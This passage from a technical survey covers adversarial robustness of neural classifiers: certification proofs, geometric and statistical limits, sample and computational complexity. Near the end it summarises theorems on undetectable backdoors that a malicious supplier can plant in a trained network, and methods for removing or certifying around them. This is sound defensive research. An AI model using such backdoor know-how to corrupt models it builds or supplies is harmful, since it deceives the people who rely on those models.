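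The simplest proof runs the network on every list, which means about 16.8 million ($64^4$) lists for four numbers from 0 to 63. These networks solve the task by attending mostly to the largest number and copying it to the output, so a proof can check the two steps separately. It first bounds how much attention the smaller numbers can take from the largest, and then how much that attention can change the output. These checks involve two or three numbers at a time, and there are only about 262,000 ($64^3$) ordered triples.

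Shorter proofs give weaker bounds when they ignore details that matter. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model's mechanism, and that more faithful explanations of it gave tighter bounds.

The main obstacle was the unexplained part of the weights. It looks like noise and usually has little effect, because its many small contributions mostly cancel. A short proof can't check every cancellation, so it has to assume that all the contributions add up in the harmful direction. A hundred random contributions of plus or minus 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1 in size, but could reach 1. These worst-case errors compound when matrices are multiplied, which makes the approach much harder for deeper networks.

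Zhang and colleagues instead use verification to test explanations. Interpretability researchers had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small as attending to earlier copies of a repeated word. At a radius of 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify that one head's main target stayed the same for all 60 test prompts, but they could certify this for only one prompt with the other head. Part of the difference may come from loose bounds, because the method only approximates how GPT-2 rescales the vectors before attention.

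Their first-layer results rest entirely on mathematical bounds. For deeper layers and the final output, they approximate the earlier blocks by a linear function, estimate the error from samples, and multiply that estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Sampling can miss the largest error by more than this factor allows, so the results for deeper layers, including those for whole models, are strong empirical evidence and not proofs, although they describe all their certificates as sound. They found no counterexample in 450 tests.

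## Limits set by data and geometry

A better verifier or training method might remove many of the limits described so far. Some theorems, however, establish limits on every classifier, or every way of training one, if the data meet certain assumptions. How much these theorems matter in practice depends largely on those assumptions, which photographs may not meet.

### Concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that holds half of the total probability, a property called concentration of measure. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the share of points farther than $r$ from such a set often falls exponentially as $r$ grows. Much smaller sets, including the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, can also be close to most points.

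Suppose an input has 3,072 values, as a CIFAR-10 image does, and each is an independent standard normal number. A typical input then has a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of these inputs wrong, with $\mu$ below ½, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives

$$\text{median distance to the nearest error} \;\leq\; -\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. With an error rate of 1%, half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, about 4% of the typical length, and 99% lie within 4.65. Lowering the error rate to one in a million raises the bound on the median only from 2.33 to 4.75.

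The proof uses the fact that a flat boundary keeps errors as far away as possible. Suppose the errors are the 1% of inputs whose first value exceeds 2.33. The distance from any other input to an error is 2.33 minus that input's first value. The median first value is 0, so the median distance is 2.33. By the inequality, any other error set of the same probability has at least as many inputs within any given distance of it.

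Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied this inequality to images with added Gaussian noise, for which it holds exactly. In five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error they could find was close to the bound. Adversarial training increased that distance mainly by lowering the error rate on noisy images. An attacker usually starts from a clean image, for which the inequality sets no limit, but most distances from clean images were also close to those of a linear classifier with the same error rate in noise.

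Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a similar bound in *Adversarial Spheres* for classifying points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. If a classifier gets a fixed share of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the dimension $d$ grows. They trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. An attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

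The bound does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. One such classifier for this task checks whether an input's length exceeds, say, 1.15. Gilmer and colleagues found that a simpler network with quadratic units learned a perfect rule when trained on an unlimited supply of fresh examples. When trained on one million examples, the same network had an estimated error rate far below one in a billion but was still vulnerable to attack. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that needs only a modest training set to classify the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack.

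### Bounds that hold even for perfect classifiers

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates bounds that need some test error from bounds that hold without any. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved bounds of the second kind by limiting how tightly each class can cluster. They considered images whose pixel values fill the cube $[0,1]^d$. Suppose the probability density of a class is never more than $U$ times the uniform density, and the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. A random image of the class is then either wrongly classified or within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of a different label, with probability at least

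$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The region with other labels fills at least half of the cube, so by concentration of measure, all but a tiny part of the cube lies within $\varepsilon$ of that region. Images of the class are safe only in this tiny part, and because the density of the class is limited, most of its images lie outside it.

For example, if two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, then $U = 2$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the theorem applies to at least 99.94% of a class. This $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the diagonal of a 3,072-dimensional cube, which is about 55 long.

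The bound is much weaker in the maximum norm. Suppose the true class depends only on whether one particular pixel is above or below ½. A classifier that checks only that pixel is always right, and a change of 8/255 can flip its answer for only 6.3% of images. A sharper form of the theorem gives 6.3% as the minimum for any classifier on classes of this density.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, instead assume that a smooth function generates each image from $k$ independent normal numbers. If this function has Lipschitz constant $L$ and no class contains more than half of the images, then the share of images within distance $\eta$ of another possible image with a different label is at least

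$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

At $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. If the images are scaled to a typical length of about $\sqrt{k}$ and $L = 1$, a change of length 2 is 20% of an image's length for $k = 100$ and 2% for $k = 10{,}000$. The relative size of the change therefore depends on the number $k$ of independent factors behind the images, not on the number of pixels. A perfect classifier changes its label only when the true class changes, so under this assumption the classes themselves must lie close together.

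### Why photographs may escape these bounds

Real images fill very little of the cube. If every pixel in a class's images varied over only half of its range, $U$ could be as large as $2^{3072}$, and Shafahi and colleagues' theorem would guarantee nothing for Euclidean distances below about 18, far above the usual perturbation limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Neighbouring pixels in photographs also usually have similar values, which concentrates the classes further.

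Shafahi and colleagues show that high dimension alone does not make classifiers easy to fool. In a thought experiment, they replace each pixel of an MNIST image with a block of $b$ by $b$ identical pixels. The perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier grows by a factor of $b$, but so does the image's Euclidean norm, so robustness relative to that norm stays the same. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool than classifiers of MNIST images enlarged to about the same number of pixels, which they attribute to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images.

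Gilmer and colleagues also tested their explanation on MNIST. They constructed a region that contains 1% of the images but lies at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from an image. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. At an error rate of about 1% on MNIST, errors therefore do not have to be that close to the images, and a network could be more robust without being more accurate.

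*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives an example on a sphere in 100 dimensions. If one class occupies a small region and the other spreads over the rest of the sphere, a change of 0.1 can move any point of the small class across the boundary. If both classes occupy small regions, a classifier can be quite robust.

A robust classifier exists if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two possible images of different classes are more than $2r$ apart, and a classifier gives each input the class of the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by at most $r$, every possible image of another class is still more than $r$ away, so the answer stays correct. This argument works in any dimension. Fawzi and colleagues use the same rule to turn a classifier that resists changes from one possible image to another into one that resists arbitrary changes of half that size.

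Researchers can't easily establish that real classes are this far apart. They can measure the closest pair of examples from different classes in a data set, but a closer pair may exist outside it. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) instead estimates how concentrated a data distribution is, a property that limits how robust any model of a given accuracy can be. Nobody can apply the nearest-image rule directly, because it requires knowing every possible image and its class.

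### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which every highly accurate classifier is vulnerable to small input changes. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input value equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ values is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

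Each of these weak values alone barely predicts the label, but their average predicts it reliably. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift the mean to $-0.03y$, and the sign is then correct only 0.13% of the time. This barely affects the first value, which is 1 or −1.

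Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against this attacker. For $p = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

The bound follows from inputs that the classifier cannot tell apart. If an attacker shifts the weak values of an input with label +1 and first value +1, the result looks exactly like an unaltered input with label −1 and a misleading first value of +1. Any answer that is correct for one is wrong for the other. The attacked inputs are 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as common as the unaltered ones they resemble, so each percentage point of standard error can allow at most 19 points of robust accuracy. For attacked inputs whose first value is misleading, the ratio is reversed, so they cannot raise the limit.

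At $\delta = 0.05$ the limit is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the first value reaches it. More training data cannot raise these limits, because they apply even to a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

But the theorem depends on an attacker who can make typical inputs of one class look like inputs of the other. If the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the attacker can't do this, and a classifier can in principle be perfectly accurate and robust. The theorem shows that some tasks have this trade-off, but not that classifying photographs is one of them. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised standard accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when there were many. The loss of accuracy could mean that the classes overlap under attack, or that networks fail to learn a robust rule that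 exists. Either could also explain the low standard accuracy of certified networks.

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, compare a learned classifier with the most accurate robust classifier rather than the most accurate classifier overall. They call a classifier robust if, for every $r$, at most a share $Kr$ of inputs lies within $r$ of its decision boundary. For normally distributed inputs, they prove that an algorithm can learn a classifier whose accuracy is as close as desired to that of the best robust one. The share of inputs within a chosen $r$ of the learned classifier's boundary is at most a constant times $Kr$. The running time grows steeply with the accuracy required. The result is compatible with Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, because even the best robust classifier has only 95% accuracy on the task in that theorem.

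Human vision is partial evidence that a photograph classifier can be both robust and accurate, since people hardly notice the changes that fool networks. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small changes, no smooth function of many independent factors can generate natural images. But nobody can compute attacks on human vision as they can on a network, so people may have weaknesses that are hard to find. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile features that people ignore.

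### How many examples robust learning needs

Even if a robust classifier exists, the training data may not be enough to find it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two classes whose average inputs are $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The entries of $\theta$ are typically about 1 in size, and each input value has added noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For $d = 3{,}072$, $d^{1/4}$ is about 7.4.

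One labelled example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. The classifier multiplies the example's values by its label, uses the results as weights, and takes the sign of the weighted sum of a new input's values. The true difference between the classes contributes about $d$ to this sum. The noise terms mostly cancel and contribute on the order of $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$, which is smaller than $d$ if the constant in $\sigma$ is small enough.

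An attacker in the maximum norm changes every value in the most harmful direction, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. With weights from a single example, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ changes the sum by about $\varepsilon\sigma d$, which exceeds $d$ unless $\varepsilon$ is below roughly $1/\sigma$. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt{n}$. Robust learning by this method therefore needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ examples, or $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

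Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. If $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, the robust error is close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. With so few examples, the best estimate of every entry of $\theta$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. The attacker can therefore subtract the whole estimate from each input of one class and add it to each input of the other, which removes the entire estimated difference between the classes. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), later work extended this gap to other norms.

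The gap depends on the kind of data. In a second case, every value is either 1 or −1 and matches a template for its class slightly more than half the time. One training example is again enough for standard accuracy. Robust linear classifiers need a number of examples that grows almost in proportion to $d$, but a classifier that first rounds every value to 1 or −1 needs only one, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding step greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness on MNIST, whose images are mostly black and white.

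CIFAR-10 has no such shortcut. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that was almost perfectly robust on its training images. On test images, its accuracy was 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. They reported that 47% was the best published result at the time. The current leader on RobustBench reaches 75.28%, so the earlier figure reflected the methods and data then in use rather than a limit for all classifiers.

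The extra examples don't all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into a part that measures ordinary accuracy, which requires labels, and a part that measures whether predictions stay the same under perturbation, which doesn't. In the Gaussian example, unlabelled inputs can be used to find the line along which the classes differ, and a few labels are then enough to tell which end belongs to which class. In the paper's experiments, unlabelled images improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

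Artificial training images can also help, as they did for the 1-Lipschitz network BRONet. But *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which adding training data lowers an adversarially trained model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network also needs enough parameters to represent a robust function. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a function $f$ with $P$ adjustable parameters that fits $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, they proved that

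$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}},$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the Euclidean Lipschitz constant. If $P$ is about $n$, the usual number needed to fit $n$ values, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt{d}$. To keep it at a fixed size as $n$ and $d$ grow, $P$ must be about $nd$.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, and $f$ fits them more closely than the noise should allow, so it has memorised some of the noise.
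- The inputs concentrate as in the Gaussian case, or come from a mixture of distributions that do.
- The parameters have limited size, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen before the data are drawn. By concentration, its values on random inputs cluster tightly around their average, so it cannot be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. If both labels are common, the probability that it fits all $n$ random examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $P$ parameters contains roughly $e^{P}$ meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to fit with reasonable probability, $P$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

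About $nd$ parameters are also enough. If the training inputs are well separated, a function can place a smooth bump of the right height at each one, and storing the inputs and labels takes $n(d+1)$ numbers. Distilling a large network into a small one does not avoid the law, since Bubeck and Sellke proved that the large network's size can improve the small one's bound only by a logarithmic factor.

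The estimate for a real data set depends on the choice of dimension. Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing $d$ with a smaller effective dimension. The table shows how much this choice changes the estimate.

| Data set | Images | Assumed dimension | $nd$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 (all pixels) | 47 million |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 15 to 150 | about 1 to 10 million |
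| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 (all values) | 150 million |
| ImageNet | 14 million | about 200,000 (all values) | 2.8 trillion |
| ImageNet | 14 million | about 700 to 7,000 | 10 to 100 billion |
| ImageNet | 14 million | about 40 | 560 million |

Bubeck and Sellke compare the second row with earlier adversarial-training experiments on MNIST, which roughly fit it. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. From the fifth row, they suggest that ImageNet networks may have lacked robustness because they were too small, but they call this highly speculative. The estimate of 40 in the last row, which comes from work they cite, would put the requirement within the range of networks that existed in 2021. They warn that such estimates may be too low, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had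 a higher dimension.

*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the law with explicit constants. For 50,000 examples and 99% confidence, this version applies to a two-class task only if at least about 26% of the labels are randomly flipped and the network fits nearly all of them. CIFAR-10 probably has few wrong labels, so 150 million parameters is a rough guide to scale and not a proven minimum.

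A large Lipschitz constant also doesn't prove that a network is easy to fool at most inputs, because it measures only the steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data with an extremely small average squared slope if it has steep spikes at the training examples and is almost flat elsewhere. The law also doesn't apply if training stops before the network starts to fit the noise, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

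Having $nd$ parameters is not enough either. The LipNeXt network has 256 million parameters, more than the table's 150 million for CIFAR-10, but it certifies fewer than half of the images at a Euclidean radius of 108/255. Adding artificial training images helps, but it raises $nd$ if the network has to fit them too. With a million training images of CIFAR-10's size, $nd$ would be about 3 billion.

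## Limits set by computation

Even when a robust classifier exists and the training data are enough to identify it, an algorithm still has to find it. Learning theorists therefore ask how many examples a learner with unlimited computing time needs, and then whether a fast learner can do as well.

### Robust learning with unlimited computing time

The usual framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives random labelled examples and a class of rules, such as all linear classifiers. A rule's robust error is the share of new inputs whose perturbation set contains a point that the rule labels wrongly. The learner succeeds if, for every distribution of the data, it outputs with probability at least $1-\delta$ a rule whose robust error is at most $\eta$ above that of the best rule in the class.

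The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "positive above $t$" on a line have VC dimension 1, because no such rule labels the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative. Linear classifiers on $d$-dimensional inputs have VC dimension $d+1$. In ordinary learning, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the learner can pick any rule in the class that makes the fewest training errors.

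Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that this method can fail for robust learning. The proof uses $3n$ images, all labeled +1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each rule in the class labels every point +1 except for $n$ hidden points, which it labels −1 and which each lie in a different image's perturbation set. The class has one rule for every choice of $n$ images, and no two rules share a hidden point. Its VC dimension is only 1 because every rule gives equal labels to two hidden points that belong to the same rule, and no rule labels both points −1 if they belong to different rules.

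Suppose that only $2n$ of the images occur, and that one rule has no hidden points near any of them. That rule is perfectly robust, but the learner sees at most $n$ of the $2n$ images in $n$ training examples. It has to choose a rule with hidden points near $n$ images without knowing which of the unseen images occur. Even if none of those $n$ images is one it has seen, on average at least half of them do occur, so the robust error is about 25% or more. Montasser and colleagues combined such classes for every $n$ into one class of VC dimension 1, for which no number of examples is enough. But a learner that may output a rule from outside the class can answer +1 everywhere, which is always right on these images.

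They also proved that every class with a finite VC dimension $v$ is robustly learnable if the learner may output a rule from outside the class. Their learner trains rules on small subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. When some rule in the class has no robust error, the learner needs on the order of $v\,v^*/\eta$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The dual VC dimension $v^*$ is the VC dimension when inputs and rules swap roles. It is of the same order as $v$ for linear classifiers, but in general it can grow exponentially with $v$. For $v = 10$, the general upper bound on $v\,v^*$ is about 20,000.

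Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, removed the factor $v^*$. Their bound is

$$O\!\left(\frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{\eta}\right)$$

examples, the same as for ordinary learning up to a constant, whatever the perturbation sets are. If no rule in the class is perfect, $\eta^2$ replaces $\eta$. They note that Montasser independently proved the bound for the case with a perfect rule slightly earlier.

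In the basic version of the method, the learner trains a separate rule on each subset of the examples and takes a majority vote. Suppose that, with example $i$ left out, the vote is wrong at some point in that example's perturbation set. Then at least half of the rules trained without example $i$ are wrong at that point, while every rule trained with it is right. So a rule that is wrong at such points for $r$ examples must come from a subset that omits all $r$ of them, and only a fraction $2^{-r}$ of subsets do. A finite VC dimension $v$ also limits how many patterns of errors the rules can produce. Together, these limits mean that when each example is left out in turn, the vote fails on at most $60v$ of them. With $v = 10$ and 60,000 examples, the expected robust error is at most 1%.

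This result is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian example, where robust learning takes on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples. That is still fewer than ordinary learning of linear classifiers takes on the hardest data, which is on the order of $d$.

The bound has little direct use for large networks, which can often fit any labelling of their training images. Their VC dimension is then at least the number of images, and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound also covers only the number of examples, not the computing time. A vote over every subset of $n$ examples needs $2^n$ rules. A random sample of subsets can replace the full vote, but the learner must still find a rule with the fewest robust errors on each subset, which may be intractable.

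### When the true label can change

These results assume that every altered input keeps the label of the original. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) instead required the learned rule to agree with the true rule at every altered input, even where the alteration changes the true label. They proved that, without assumptions about the data, no nontrivial class of rules can be learned to this standard from an efficient number of examples, even if the attacker can change only one bit. For example, suppose the first two bits of every input are equal and the true rule copies one of them. The learner can't tell which one from any amount of data, but flipping either bit makes the two candidate rules disagree.

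Learning a robust classifier can take too many examples even when the data are uniformly random. Suppose an input has 1,000 random bits and is positive only if 40 particular bits are all 1. A random input is positive with probability $2^{-40}$, so a million examples will almost certainly all be negative and give almost no information about which 40 bits matter. Yet an attacker who can flip 20 bits can turn about half of all inputs into positive ones. For rules of this kind on $n$ bits, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that a polynomial number of examples is enough if the attacker can flip on the order of $\log n$ bits, but not if the number of flips grows faster. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) shows that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of bits the attacker can flip.

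### Tasks that defeat fast learners

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) suggested in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that networks may be fragile because robust classifiers are too hard to compute from data. They constructed a task that a learner with unlimited time can learn robustly from on the order of $d$ examples, but that no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn robustly.

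A statistical query algorithm works with averages over the data instead of individual examples. It chooses a function of the input and label and receives that function's average, with a small error. Most known learning algorithms fit this description, including gradient descent, which follows an average over examples at each step.

The two classes in this task differ along a few hidden directions of a high-dimensional space. In all other directions, both follow the same normal distribution. In a small version, one class takes the values −1 and 1 along a hidden direction, with probability 1/2 each. The other takes 0 with probability 2/3 and $\pm\sqrt{3}$ with probability 1/6 each. For both classes, the average value is 0, the average square is 1 and the average cube is 0, as for a standard normal variable. But the two sets of values are at least 0.73 apart, so anyone who knows the direction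 can classify robustly.

The full construction matches many more of these averages, blurs the values slightly, and uses several hidden directions to widen the gap. A query then gives almost the same answer for both classes unless it lines up with the hidden directions, and the number of possible choices of those directions is exponential in a power of $d$.

As described so far, this task is hard to learn even without an attacker. Bubeck and colleagues made ordinary learning easy by adding one more input value, which is 0 for one class and a small number $\rho$ for the other. A learner can read the label from this value, but an attacker who can change the input by more than $\rho$ can hide it. Robust learning then takes a number of queries exponential in a power of $d$, even if the answers are extremely precise. The proof doesn't cover methods that use individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour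 classification, though Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for those too.

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, replaced the restriction to statistical queries with a standard cryptographic assumption. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, pointed out that the efficient robust classifier in the 2018 paper's task tolerates only a fixed number of changed bits. They built a task whose robust classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits, but no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing against their attacker. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. They also constructed tasks for which robust classifiers exist but none runs efficiently.

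Gourdeau and colleagues gave a simpler construction that starts from any task that is hard to learn. They repeat every input bit several times and add the correct label as a final bit. With three copies of each bit, the input 101 with label 1 becomes 111 000 111 1. A classifier that outputs the last bit is always right on unaltered inputs. An attacker who can flip one bit can change the last bit but cannot change the majority in any group of three, so a robust classifier exists. But finding one requires solving the original hard task.

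### How artificial these tasks are

These learning tasks combine a fragile feature that reveals the label with a problem chosen because it is hard. Photographs may also contain fragile features that predict the label, but nobody has shown that learning from the remaining features is hard in the same way. Bubeck and colleagues call this the most important open question for their explanation.

Degwekar and colleagues proved that any task for which an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn would yield a one-way function and, under further conditions, a weak form of public-key cryptography. They would find it very surprising if image classification yielded such tools, so they suggest that when a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient algorithm can probably find it, though researchers may not have discovered that algorithm yet.

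That is a reasonable argument against treating the constructed tasks as a model of photographs, but it doesn't guarantee a practical algorithm. The proof covers only tasks where a single efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner. "Efficient" here means polynomial time, which can still be far too slow.

### Efficient robust learners for Gaussian data

Robust learning can take polynomial time if the inputs follow a simple distribution. A standard method for normally distributed inputs fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies each input by the polynomial's sign. For many classes of classifiers, this method is nearly as accurate as the best classifier in the class. However, the polynomial can change sign in many places, so a large share of inputs may lie near the learned boundary even when the best classifier is robust.

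*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns a classifier with error at most $\mathrm{opt} + O(\eta)$, where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the error of the best linear classifier. At most a share $O(r + \eta)$ of inputs lies within Euclidean distance $r$ of the learned classifier's boundary. The running time is $d^{\tilde{O}(1/\eta^2)}$, where $d$ is the input dimension and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds for a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian.

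The algorithm limits how often random noise changes the answer, then flips the labels of isolated points. Flipping these labels can erase a thin band between two parallel boundaries, so the method does not extend to more complicated shapes.

As the previous section explained, Lange and colleagues' 2026 algorithm covers every classifier with at most a share $Kr$ of inputs within $r$ of its boundary, for every $r$. A linear classifier has $K$ of about 0.8, while a combination of $m$ linear boundaries may need $K$ of order $m$. If $\mathrm{opt}_K$ is the lowest error of any such classifier, the learned one has error at most $\mathrm{opt}_K + \eta$ and at most a share $O(Kr)$ of inputs within $r$ of its boundary. The running time is

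$$d^{\,\tilde{O}(K^2/\eta^2 + K^4r^2/\eta^4)}.$$

For fixed $K$ and $\eta$, this running time is polynomial in $d$, but it is far too long for images. With $d = 3{,}072$, $K = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the first term in the exponent is 100 even without constants and logarithms, so the algorithm needs about $10^{349}$ steps. Statistical query algorithms need almost as long to learn an accurate classifier without any robustness requirement. Requiring robustness therefore adds little to the running time when $Kr$ is no larger than about $\eta$.

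The natural approach would be to fit a polynomial that varies little within distance $r$ of a typical input, but finding a polynomial's largest value over a ball is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial $Q(x, a)$ with one extra input $a$, an idea they credit to the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol. They require that

$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\| \leq \partial_a Q(x,a),$$

so $Q$ never changes faster with $x$ than it rises with $a$. Suppose $y$ is within distance $r$ of $x$. On the way from $(x, r)$ to $(y, 0)$, the fall in $a$ lowers $Q$ by at least as much as the change in $x$ can raise it. A similar argument from $(x, -r)$ gives a lower bound, so

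$$Q(x,-r) \leq Q(y,0) \leq Q(x,r).$$

The classifier compares $Q(x,0)$ with a threshold, and its answer is stable near $x$ if the threshold lies outside this range. Like interval training, the method includes bounds in the training problem. The actual algorithm enforces the condition only approximately and then smooths the polynomial, so the bounds can fail for a small share of inputs.

Choosing $K$ can still involve a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because a larger $K$ may lower $\mathrm{opt}_K$ but allows more inputs near the boundary. The result is consistent with the hardness of Bubeck and colleagues' task, whose data are not Gaussian in the hidden directions. Lange and colleagues note that learning their class can take exponentially many examples if nothing is assumed about the data.

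### Backdoors in networks that someone else trained

Verification is NP-complete in the worst case, and a malicious supplier can build a hard case. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022, under cryptographic assumptions, that a network can carry a backdoor that no efficient test detects. As Lange and colleagues describe the theorem, the supplier can then control the output with a tiny change to the input, and such a change can exist for every input.

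The theorem also limits what a buyer can certify. A sound verifier cannot certify the backdoored network at any input where a change within the perturbation set makes the answer wrong. An efficient verifier that regularly certified the honest network at those inputs would distinguish the two networks, which the theorem rules out. So where the theorem applies, efficient verifiers almost always fail to certify the honest network at those inputs too. High test accuracy and failed attacks don't rule out a backdoor either.

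The theorem does not show that every network has a backdoored version that can't be detected. A buyer can require a network that a verifier can certify, such as one trained on interval bounds or built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. A sound certificate is valid no matter who trained the network, as long as the certificate covers the arithmetic of the deployed system. It does not rule out triggers outside the perturbation set.

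A buyer may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Lange and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan that combines the network's answers to several related queries. It works, for example, if the uncorrupted function is linear or a polynomial of low degree. The linear case shows the principle. If $f$ is linear, then for any $s$,

$$f(x) = f(x + s) - f(s).$$

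If the backdoor corrupts only a small share of inputs and $s$ is random and varied enough, $x+s$ and $s$ will probably both avoid the corrupted inputs, even if $x$ is one of them. The user can get an answer with each of several values of $s$ and take the most common one, without running the network on $x$.

Randomized smoothing can help for a similar reason, because its certificate is valid for any base classifier, including one with a backdoor. Lange and colleagues instead propose using their robust learner to train a replacement. The buyer labels fresh Gaussian inputs with the supplied network and runs the learner on them. At most an $O(Kr)$ fraction of Gaussian inputs then lies within distance $r$ of the replacement's decision boundary, whether or not the original was robust. The replacement roughly keeps the original's predictions if the original was close to a robust classifier. It may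 still misclassify some inputs that contain the trigger.

For non-Gaussian data, Lange and colleagues point to another 2026 method, testable sanitization. It takes a classifier that its supplier claims is robust and either rejects it or returns a similar classifier with a robustness guarantee. The guaranteed radius is smaller than the claimed radius by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, which is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, for a method that must work on every distribution. On CIFAR-10 that factor is about 55, so a claimed Euclidean radius of 0.5 would shrink to roughly 0.009.

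## Guarantees for controllers and reinforcement-learning policies

Unlike a classifier's output, a policy's action affects the next input, so a small error can grow from step to step. For example, if a system multiplies any uncorrected deviation from its target by 1.2 at each step, a deviation of 0.01 grows to about 0.38 in 20 steps. Proving that a small input change alters each action only slightly is therefore not enough to guarantee how the whole run ends.

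### Decisions with altered observations

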